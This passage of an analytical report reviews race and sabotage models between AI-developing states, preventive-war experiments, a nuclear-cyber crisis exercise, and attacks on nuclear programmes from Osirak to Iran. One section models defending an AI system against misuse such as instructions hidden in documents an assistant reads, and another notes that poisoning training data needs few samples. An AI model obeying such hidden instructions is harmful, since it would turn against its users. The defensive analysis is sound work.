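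Both remedies would be easier to apply to firms than to states, since a government can require its own companies to hold deposits or share profits. A promise between the United States and China to share the prize faces Fearon's commitment problem, because no higher authority can enforce it.

Tan also doubts that a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs in one of these ways. In the coordination game, a warning shot could slow the race without any new policy by convincing both sides that *D* is larger than they had thought. It would do little if each side blamed the disaster on the other's carelessness and concluded that it had to build advanced AI first.

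### What leaders and laggards gain from a pause

The games so far treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. If one side wins safely, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Winning by racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses *C*, while winning after a pause carries no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

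A side's chance of winning depends on its lead and on how uncertain the technology is. When the model's uncertainty measure is 0.1, racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 82%. If both sides race, the advantage cancels out but the risk remains.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest. In the last column, the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

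| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Evenly matched rivals | A clear leader and a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 5, evenly matched rivals need to trust each other in order to pause. A clear leader would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. At a cost of 2, the leader still pauses, but the laggard races to try to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion".

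They do not include sabotage, but their formulas show what it might do. Suppose a leader that has paused sabotages the laggard and doubles its own lead. The leader's chance of winning against a racing laggard rises from 62% to 92%. But the laggard also becomes slightly more inclined to race, because it has less to lose by gambling. It now pauses only if *C* is above about 4.1, compared with 3.6 before. Suppose instead that the laggard sabotages the leader and draws level. If *C* is 5, a pause that was stable before the sabotage would then depend on trust.

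After a mutual pause in this model, one side still ends up with superintelligence, and that superintelligence is always safe. If the two sides are equal, the pause is worth 0.5 to each on average, and neither breaks it if *C* is above about 1.6. If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, it would be worth 0 to each side, and *C* would have to be above about 5.7 for both sides to keep to it. The case for a true moratorium is therefore weaker than the model's case for a pause, though someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction would probably put *C* far above either figure.

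Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived value of *C* is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes from 2023 onwards. This evidence is indirect, because polls measure what the public fears and a government can fund a safety institute while its country continues to race.

### Games in which countries can sabotage each other

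In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a series of games where each can choose sabotage as an explicit policy. In the simplest game, which they play once, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

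The payoffs below are invented to match that result. They also include a loss, *r*, which both countries suffer unless both cooperate. In the simplest game, *r* is zero.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 3, 3 | −*r*, 4 − *r* |
| US sabotages | 4 − *r*, −*r* | 1 − *r*, 1 − *r* |

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each of these makes the competition worse.

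The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Suppose that *r* is zero, a payoff one round later is worth 90% as much, and sabotage in one round leads to mutual sabotage in every later round. Permanent cooperation is then worth 30 to each country, while cheating is worth 13 (4 now and 9 later), so the threat of future sabotage is enough to sustain cooperation.

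A breakthrough can remove the threat of punishment. Suppose a country that cheats has some chance of gaining a lasting lead, after which it gets 4 in every round because its rival can no longer respond. Cheating is then the better choice if that chance is above about 63%. A successful preemptive strike has a similar effect, because it destroys the rival's ability to punish the attacker.

Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, from misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI to more countries. In the table, once *r* is greater than 1, each country's best response to cooperation is to cooperate too. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium, so the countries would also need some reason to trust each other.

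However, accumulated risk does not automatically lead to restraint. A risk that both countries will face whatever they do next cancels out when they compare their options, like the catastrophe in Tan's model. Only the risk that another round of racing or sabotage would add gives them a reason to stop. The cooperation Root has in mind would support nonproliferation. That might mean keeping AGI away from other countries, which the United States and China could agree to do without slowing their own projects.

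#### Building one's own inputs and degrading the rival's

In Clancy and Naugle's diagram, countries choose which inputs to build up or attack, rather than choosing between policies as they do in Root's model. The diagram has no payoffs or equilibrium, but it shows how investment responds to a shortage. When a country needs more of an input than it has, it invests to close the gap. The new supply lets its AI sector grow until another input runs short. If a shortage lasts too long, growth stalls and demand for the other inputs also falls.

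Suppose a nation has enough chips for 100 units of computing, enough water for 80 and enough electricity for 60. It can run 60 units. If a rival destroys a quarter of its chips, the nation can still run 60, and it has little reason to replace the lost chips until it has more electricity. If the rival destroys a quarter of its electricity supply instead, computing falls to 45 units. The nation has a strong reason to invest in power stations, but it may buy fewer chips in the meantime because it can't run all the chips it has.

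One act of sabotage can therefore raise a rival's spending on one input and lower its spending on another. A nation that can restore its power supply in months has less reason to cut its chip orders than one that needs years.

The diagram also contains an arms-race loop. If a nation judges its position by its rival's AI power, it invests more as that power grows and tries harder to degrade it. Clancy and Naugle expect growth to level off eventually as each nation runs out of resources at home and abroad, and an attack could bring that limit closer. Because the diagram has no numbers, they can't say whether an attack would provoke more investment than it prevented.

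Clancy and Naugle leave two kinds of sabotage for later work: corrupting a rival's training data and tampering with its chip supply. Help Net Security notes that corrupting the data may take little effort, because researchers have found that an attacker needs about the same number of corrupted samples however large the data set is. Clancy and Naugle's diagram also leaves out how hard covert attacks can be to trace.

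### A defender that finds and repairs flaws

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender with a separate budget for defence, which no country has in the race models above. The defender protects an AI system from someone searching for a way to misuse it, for example by hiding instructions in a document that an AI assistant will read.

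They first show that repeated testing can make such a system safe if the number of possible attacks is limited, testers always have some chance of finding each one, and every repair works and lasts. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one. By their formula, there is then at least a 95% chance of repairing them all within about 990 rounds.

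Stopping every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair covers many similar attacks. Suppose each round tries one of 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair stops only the attack that testers found, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 10 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29.

New attacks may also appear as the system gains abilities, such as reading longer documents. The system may therefore never be free of flaws, even if testers eventually find and fix each one.

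#### The price of deterrence

Majumdar and Chavan then model spending. The defender moves first and pays to find a flaw before the attacker does, at a rate *m*, and to end a successful attack through repair, at a rate μ. The attacker sees these investments and chooses how hard to search. If it searches at a rate *x*, it finds the flaw first with probability *x*/(*x* + *m*) and then benefits until the defender repairs the damage.

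The attacker's best search rate is √(θ*m*/μ) − *m*, or zero if that is negative. Here θ measures how attractive the target is. It rises with the benefit of a successful attack and with the attacker's skill, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. The attacker gives up when *m* × μ is at least θ. Doubling the discovery rate therefore does as much for deterrence as doubling the repair rate. If the attacker does not give up, it succeeds with probability

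1 − √(*m*μ/θ).

The defender weighs the cost of its investments against the loss from successful attacks. If its existing defences don't already deter the attacker, its best plan takes one of five forms. The table gives an example of each, calculated from Majumdar and Chavan's formulas with invented numbers. The target has a θ of 9, the defender loses 12 per unit of time from a successful attack, and discovery and repair both start at a rate of 1.

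| Cost per unit of discovery, repair | Defender's best plan | Discovery rate | Repair rate | Attacker's search rate | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 12 | Invest in neither | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 1, 12 | Discovery only | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 3, 0.5 | Repair only | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| 1, 2 | Both, but attacks continue | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
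| 0.5, 2 | Full deterrence | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When discovery costs 1 and repair costs 2, the defender invests in both and still leaves the attacker a one in three chance of success. It spends 3 and expects to lose 2 to attacks, for a total of 5, while full deterrence would cost about 5.5. A developer that suffers break-ins may therefore have spent the amount that best served its own interest.

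If the price of repair fell from 2 to about 0.9, the defender would raise its repair rate to 3 and cut its discovery rate to about 1.3. Attacks would still have a one in three chance of succeeding, but they would cause less damage because each would end sooner.

The attacker's effort can also rise before it falls, as in Zhuang and Bier's example. When the repair rate is 1, raising the discovery rate from 1 to 2.25 increases the attacker's search rate from 2 to 2.25. The search rate returns to 2 at a discovery rate of 4, and the attacker gives up only at a discovery rate of 9. But a higher discovery rate never makes a successful attack more likely.

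#### From misuse to sabotage and theft

These results could apply to a rival that breaks into a developer's network to slow a training run, because the rival stops benefiting once the developer removes it from the network. They fit the theft of model weights less well, because a thief keeps its copy after the developer repairs the flaw. Investing in discovery would therefore help a developer worried mainly about theft more than the model suggests.

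The defender also counts only its own losses. In the example where it invests in both, full deterrence becomes the best plan if the defender loses 18 per unit of time from a successful attack instead of 12. If a company loses 12 and its country loses another 6, the company will accept break-ins that its government would want to prevent. The government could address this by paying for part of the company's security or requiring a higher standard of security.

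### Predictions about the rival's investment

In most of the models, a rival's investment means its speed of development, but in Majumdar and Chavan's model it means effort spent on attacks.

| Model | What players can do | Prediction for the rival's investment | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) | Keep to a baseline pace or accelerate | Accelerates if the prize outweighs the danger; otherwise may match restraint | No attacks to attribute |
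| Tan | Deploy or wait | Deploys early however great the shared danger | No attacks to attribute |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Build or pause | May match a pause if the risk is high enough | No attacks to attribute |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause | A laggard keeps racing at dangers that would make a leader pause | No attacks to attribute |
| Root | Cooperate, sabotage or, in one version, strike first | Sabotages unless accumulating risks make cooperation worthwhile | Not among the complications it adds |
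| Clancy and Naugle | Build up inputs and degrade the rival's | Invests more in whatever is scarce, until it reaches its limits | Left out |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Defender invests in discovery and repair; attacker searches for flaws | Attack effort may rise at first, then falls to zero | Left out, since the defender never retaliates |

None of these models includes a victim that has to work out who attacked it. None combines spending on development, sabotage and defence with costly retaliation in a single game, so none can show whether sabotaging an AI project would reduce the rival's total effort or redirect it into rebuilding and revenge. The race models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, so they can't represent a government that wants to pause while its leading firms want to race, or a firm that fears a competitor at home more than one abroad.

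## Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises

The models so far assume that players work out their best response and act on it. Researchers can test this by having people play the same games for money. They can also run crisis exercises, in which teams respond to a fictional emergency. These exercises are closer to real decisions than the games are, but they have no right answer that researchers can calculate.

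### Preventive war for small stakes

Abbink and colleagues had 470 students in Nanjing play a game that models the commitment problem. A rising and a declining player divide 10 tokens in a first stage and 10 more in a second. In each stage, the rising player offers a share, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens and ends the game, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player wins 80% of fights in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

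Fighting at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the declining player should always fight at once. If its chance of winning an early fight is 70%, fighting is worth only 9 tokens, and an offer of 9 should prevent a fight. Only the declining player can start a fight, so it never has to fear an attack, which separates the preventive motive from the preemptive one.

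Participants played 20 rounds, with randomly drawn partners in every version except one.

| Version | Change from the basic game | Predicted rate of early war | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | None | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | Declining player wins 70% of early fights | 0% | 41.0% |
| Binding promise | Rising player fixes its second offer in advance | 0% | 44.3% |
| Conversation | Players exchange messages for two minutes first | 100% | 28.9% |
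| Same partner | Pairs and roles stay fixed for all 20 rounds | 100% | 37.4% |
| Costly war | A fight costs each player 9 | 0% | 26.8% |
| Cheap war | A fight costs each player 1 | 100% | 71.8% |

The smaller shift reduced wars by about 16 percentage points, instead of the 100 that the theory predicts. This was partly because about half of the rising players' first offers in that version were below 9 tokens, and the theory predicts war after an offer that low even with the smaller shift. Nearly two thirds of the wars followed such offers.

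In the basic game, declining players fought only 47% of the time when offered 10 tokens, although in theory they should always have fought. But accepting gave them a sure 10, while fighting meant an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 5. Someone who dislikes risk could reasonably take the 10, which was also exactly half the total. Fighting would have earned them only one more token on average, worth about three American cents.

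Binding promises helped less than predicted because rising players promised too little in 42% of cases. Declining players' average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens, while rising players earned about the same as before, even though in theory the rising player should receive the whole benefit of avoiding war.

Rising players in the basic game could announce their second offer without being bound by it, and these announcements had no effect. Two minutes of free conversation halved the rate of war. Many pairs agreed to split the tokens evenly, some by dividing each stage's 10 tokens in half. The declining player then had to trust the rising player to offer 5 again after the declining player had lost its advantage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 31% of the time after a conversation, compared with 66% in the basic game. A government negotiating over AGI would have far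 more to gain from breaking such a promise than the players in this experiment did.

The cost of fighting mattered most. War almost disappeared in the later rounds when it was costly, but when it was cheap, declining players fought 65% of the time even after an offer of 10, and larger offers made no clear difference. If sabotage lets a declining state attack without losing much, concessions may do little to prevent it. However, a fight in this game settles the contest permanently, whereas sabotaging a data centre would not.

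In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) have registered a follow-up that comes closer to hassling, because the declining player can use sanctions to limit the shift in power. They expect war when the two economies are moderately integrated, since the shift is then large and sanctions are weak. They expect peace when integration is high, because the declining player can credibly threaten severe sanctions.

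### Striking first out of fear

Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* describes a game in which both players can attack. In the original experiment by Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), two strangers at separate computers each started with 1,500 yen and could press a button within one minute. If neither pressed it, both kept their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and the ability to press. The only benefit of pressing was protection from the other player's attack.

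In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), when both players in a pair could press a button to hurt the other, almost half did. When only one player in each pair could press the button, and so had no attack to fear, just 1 of 26 paid to hurt the stranger they were paired with.

Mifune and colleagues repeated the two-sided game with 176 students in Japan, who started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500. Only 19.3% struck. With less to lose, a player needs to be more suspicious to justify striking. If each player is equally likely to be first when both try to strike, a player who could lose 500 yen is better off striking, on average, when the other is more than 33% likely to strike. With a possible loss of 1,000 yen, the threshold is about 18%.

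By this measure, players in the first experiment were right to be afraid, because almost half of the others struck. In the second, the average player would have earned more by waiting. The same fear can therefore be justified in one situation and mistaken in another, depending on how many people share it.

Mifune and colleagues also grouped the students by which of two painters they preferred. Students struck members of their own group and the other group equally often. Real national rivalries had more effect in *War or Peace?*, an experiment with American, Chinese and Japanese students. After an initial game with a red button, players could choose a blue button for a purely defensive strike. Most who had pressed the red button switched to the blue one, whatever the other player's nationality. Only 15% of the Chinese participants kept to the red button against a Japanese player, and 24% of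 the Japanese did so against a Chinese player. Both groups did so less often against Americans.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied a longer game in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can disable the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far and most of its future income, and can't strike back. Up to 80% of participants struck. They found no sign of pure nastiness, but participants strongly feared it from each other. Mutual trust considerably reduced the hostility.

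Repetition may help explain the higher rate, because a player who waits faces a new risk of attack in every round. If the chance of an attack is 5% per round, the chance of at least one attack in 12 rounds is about 46%. The risk to rival AI developers would accumulate similarly over several years, although they would also have more time to build trust.

### What assured retaliation does

Neither of these games lets a victim retaliate. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added retaliation in *Arms Races and Conflict*, in which 228 students in Australia played in pairs. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars, could buy one "rocket" for a dollar, and could strike for 1.50. A final round allowed only strikes.

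A player with more rockets than the opponent could strike safely. The victim lost all its earnings so far and 90% of its later ones, and could no longer strike. If both players had the same number, a strike disabled both. A player who struck with fewer rockets disabled only itself. Nobody could make money by striking, so in equilibrium nobody strikes or buys rockets.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
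|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | 7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | 7.60 |
| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | 2.43 |
| Same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | 3.27 |

When rockets were visible, nobody struck an equally armed opponent. Twelve pairs kept the peace by buying a rocket in every round, which cost each player $12, while the average participant in the experiment took home $31.50. In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as the gap appeared.

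Hiding the rockets reduced strikes because a player could no longer tell whether a strike would be suicidal. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of these players struck. In Zhuang and Bier's model, by contrast, a defender gains by showing its defences. A failed attacker in that model loses only its effort, so secrecy gives it little reason to hold back, whereas a failed attacker in the rocket game loses nearly everything. Most failed attempts to sabotage an AI project would probably do the attacker little harm, which makes visible defences the better deterrent.

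Retaliation in the rocket game is automatic, and everyone knows who attacked. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to retaliation when it is certain. It can't show whether a victim would carry out a threat that would also hurt itself, or how an attacker would behave if it expected to remain anonymous.

The version with a head start more closely resembles a race between a leader and a laggard. Nine leaders struck in the first round. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Leaders were apparently most likely to strike when the laggard was close enough to overtake them. Inequality also encouraged attacks in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016). Three-person groups facing a single person struck at the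 highest rate, although the researchers had expected the most strikes against groups.

The head start also reduced spending on rockets, partly because strikes ended many contests early. But among the pairs that stayed at peace, those with a head start still spent only $3.17 per player, compared with $10.38 for those without one. In three of the nine peaceful pairs with a head start, the weaker player bought no rockets. This is some evidence that a visible threat can discourage a rival's investment in weapons, though the peaceful pairs may have contained unusually trusting people. The players could not invest in anything that resembled AI development, so the experiment did not test whether a threat discourages that kind of spending.

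In the version with trade, the two players bargained in each round over 7 dollars, which was always more than their usual earnings combined. If they agreed on a division, they received their shares instead of those earnings. Otherwise, they received only the usual earnings. A strike ended the bargaining for all later rounds, so the players had more to lose from fighting. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%, but players still spent about as much on rockets for protection.

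### Dividing resources between attack and defence

In the rocket game, a player's rockets serve for both attack and defence, so the player never has to choose between them. Attacker-defender contests assign attack and defence to different people. In the version used for *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, each person starts with 10 units and decides how many to spend. Spent units are always lost. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes the defender's unspent units. Otherwise, both keep what they did not spend.

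Neither player has a single best amount to spend, because an opponent who could predict it could block the attack or exceed the defence. Each must therefore choose the amount at random. *Political games of attack and defence*, by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu's research group, gives the equilibrium, in which neither side should spend more than about 63% of its resources. The attacker should refrain from attacking about 37% of the time and seldom make a weak attack, while the defender should rarely leave itself undefended.

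If players can spend any fraction of a unit, these rules imply the following averages.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources spent | 26% | 37% |
| Gained or lost through successful attacks | Gains 26% | Loses 26% |
| Resources at the end, as a share of the start | 100% | 37% |

The attack succeeds about 37% of the time. The attacker gains nothing on average, but the defender loses almost two thirds of its resources, more through its own spending on defence than through theft. An AI developer facing many possible intruders could similarly lose more to security spending than to intrusions.

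Other experiments study conflict between teams. In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, three attackers faced three defenders, and some participants also risked losing their money by chance. The stress of this risk made groups more aggressive. An AI developer troubled by unexplained failures might react the same way, even if no rival had caused them. In *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, 528 participants played 24 rounds. Success in attack was associated with being unpredictable, and success in defence with tracking what the attackers did.

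Roles are fixed in these contests, so a defender can't retaliate and an attacker has nothing to protect. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues come closer to the choice facing an AI developer, because their players divide effort between producing resources and seizing the other player's. When defeated players could destroy their resources, players sometimes put less effort into seizing them. Players also put considerably less effort into seizure when they met the same people repeatedly. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often only after substantial conflict and after players had sent costly signals of peaceful intent.

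Threatening to destroy what an attacker wants would discourage theft but not sabotage. If a developer erased its model weights during a break-in, a thief would get nothing, but a saboteur would have achieved its aim.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis exercise with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included officials, military officers, academics and students. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about 15% identified themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts.

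Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 possible actions.

Schneider and colleagues varied whether a team had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyberweapon against the neighbour's nuclear control systems that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour had the same weapon against the team.

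| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. If the teams were spread evenly across the four positions, the 21% and 11% in the last column represent only about six and three teams, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The pattern in the use of the exploit is much stronger.

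The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on its command system. Although the cyberattack seemed less escalatory than bombing, 19 plans combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces.

Mutual vulnerability discouraged players from sabotage when the stakes were moderate, but not when they expected the worst. In the first crisis, teams that were themselves vulnerable used the exploit about half as often as teams that were not. In the second, nearly all of them used it. Some explained that they had to assume their own command system was already compromised and wanted to gain time.

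Fear seemed to encourage cyberattacks and discourage nuclear ones. Vulnerable teams were no more willing to launch nuclear weapons, and many players said the vulnerability made them more cautious because their own weapons might not work. A nuclear strike would also invite a nuclear response, whereas the cyberattack looked like a low-risk way to remove the danger, much like the button in the preemptive strike game. States that fear a rival's AI may likewise avoid open war but still be quick to use sabotage.

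Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team ordered nuclear retaliation for a successful attack on its command system, even if no nuclear weapon had been used. Such measures can strengthen deterrence but also make accidental war more likely.

The teams had no live opponent, and the second crisis was the same whatever they had done in the first. The exercise therefore shows which first moves people choose and how they justify them, but not how a rival would respond or whether the two sides would escalate. The exploit was also deliberately more powerful than any a state is likely to have, so the teams had an unusually strong reason to use it.

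But the players' confidence went beyond what they had been told. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability contained the same warnings about uncertainty, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second crisis, more than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Officials planning to sabotage an AI project could be similarly overconfident about a tool whose effects they had never tested. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more backup connections, partly to make potential attackers less confident of success.

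## What states have done to rivals' nuclear and AI programmes

The laboratory games and the crisis exercise end soon after an attack, so they don't cover what a victim does over the following years. The best record of that comes from nuclear programmes, which states have attacked more than a dozen times since 1941. Inspectors and defectors later revealed how some of the victims responded. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes an early case from the Second World War. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and the plant lost a few months of production. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

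### Osirak, 1981

In June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel had been considering an attack for years. According to Fuhrmann, it had proposed joint strikes to Iran in 1977. Iran declined, but Iranian jets attacked Iraq's nuclear research site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran.

Scholars disagree about how long the Israeli raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because the reactor may not have been bringing Iraq closer to one. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium, the bomb material that reactors produce. French technicians and international inspectors would also have been watching it.

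Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid on the Osirak reactor but started one afterwards. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower. The programme wasted much of its effort, but ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Iraq began its secret programme in September 1981, three months after the Osirak raid, according to an analysis quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who worked on the programme and later defected, said in 2003 that its staff had grown from 400 to 7,000 and investment in it from $400 million to $10 billion. Some of his other claims proved unreliable, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

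The raid's defenders can reply that Iraq might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and that a working reactor would have made this easier. Braut-Hegghammer's account does not rule this out. But if she is right, the raid made a bomb both harder to build and more attractive to Iraq, and the second effect was stronger, as in the backlash example, where sabotage raises the adversary's effort.

Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It fired missiles at Israel in 1991, some of them towards the nuclear site at Dimona, but that was during the Gulf War. That war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme.

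### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria had almost finished building in secret at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. American officials said North Korea had helped build it. Syria cleared away the ruins, put up another building and denied that there had ever been a reactor. It did not retaliate, and nobody has found a serious attempt to replace the reactor.

Syria may have given up because it depended on a foreign supplier, whereas Iraq had many trained scientists of its own. Israel also did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, which spared Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, some of the public pressure to respond. But civil war broke out in 2011, leaving only about three and a half years of evidence on whether Syria would try again.

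### Stuxnet and later sabotage at Natanz

The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The worm changed the speed of the Natanz centrifuges until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

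American officials said Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Many outside analysts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran soon replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept producing enriched uranium. By late 2013, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Iran had planned a large expansion before Stuxnet, so we can't attribute all of this growth to the attack, but it clearly didn't persuade Iran to invest less.

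Iran also built up its ability to carry out cyberattacks. American officials blamed it for a virus that wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and for attacks that disrupted the websites of American banks. Sanctions may have motivated these attacks as much as Stuxnet did.

Two later acts of sabotage had clearer consequences. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and Iran announced it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In April 2021, another explosion cut the plant's power. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that a weapon normally requires. Iran presented this as a response to the sabotage, though it was also negotiating over American sanctions and may have wanted a bargaining chip. The resulting stockpile became a main concern of the governments that later bombed Iran.

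### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment sites, according to LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) covers the same report. American intelligence estimated that Iran could have built a bomb in three to six months before the strikes and would have needed nine to twelve months after them, so the strikes added about six months.

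The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After two months of war, the estimate was still nine to twelve months. According to LB.ua, this was partly because the Americans had mostly bombed conventional forces, leaders and the defence industry.

The estimates measure how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so they don't fall just because time passes. If Iran had started right after the June 2025 strikes and kept to the estimated pace, it could have had a bomb by about the spring of 2026. The unchanged estimate suggests either that Iran had made little progress or that American agencies couldn't detect the progress it had made.

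Iran's nuclear programme has become much harder to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, used to inspect Iranian facilities almost daily. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of an IAEA report, records that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency in July 2025. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures that September but cancelled the agreement in November. A year later, the agency still could not locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or about 8,600 kg of less enriched material, as The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The 60% stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack.

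An attack that drives out inspectors makes later mistaken attacks more likely. In the earlier example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, the other state found proof of secret arming half the time, and it attacked in 44% of cases. If it finds proof only 20% of the time, it attacks in about 74% of cases, and three quarters of those attacks hit a state that was not arming.

Iran has meanwhile invested in sites that are harder to bomb. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, the tunnel complex near Natanz, in 2026 than in any earlier period. The increase began around January 2026, before the second war, according to OKDiario's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (2026). Workers have reinforced the tunnel entrances and removed piles of excavated rock, which suggests they have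 moved on to construction inside. The images don't show whether the tunnels contain centrifuges.

The purpose of some other construction is uncertain. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes a second buried site, where visible work began in December 2025. One analyst thinks it could be a missile base. *Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites despite diplomacy* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Iran has also restored missile and drone factories. No published data show whether Iran's total nuclear spending has risen. Iran has lost plants and leading scientists, and an American blockade has restricted its trade.

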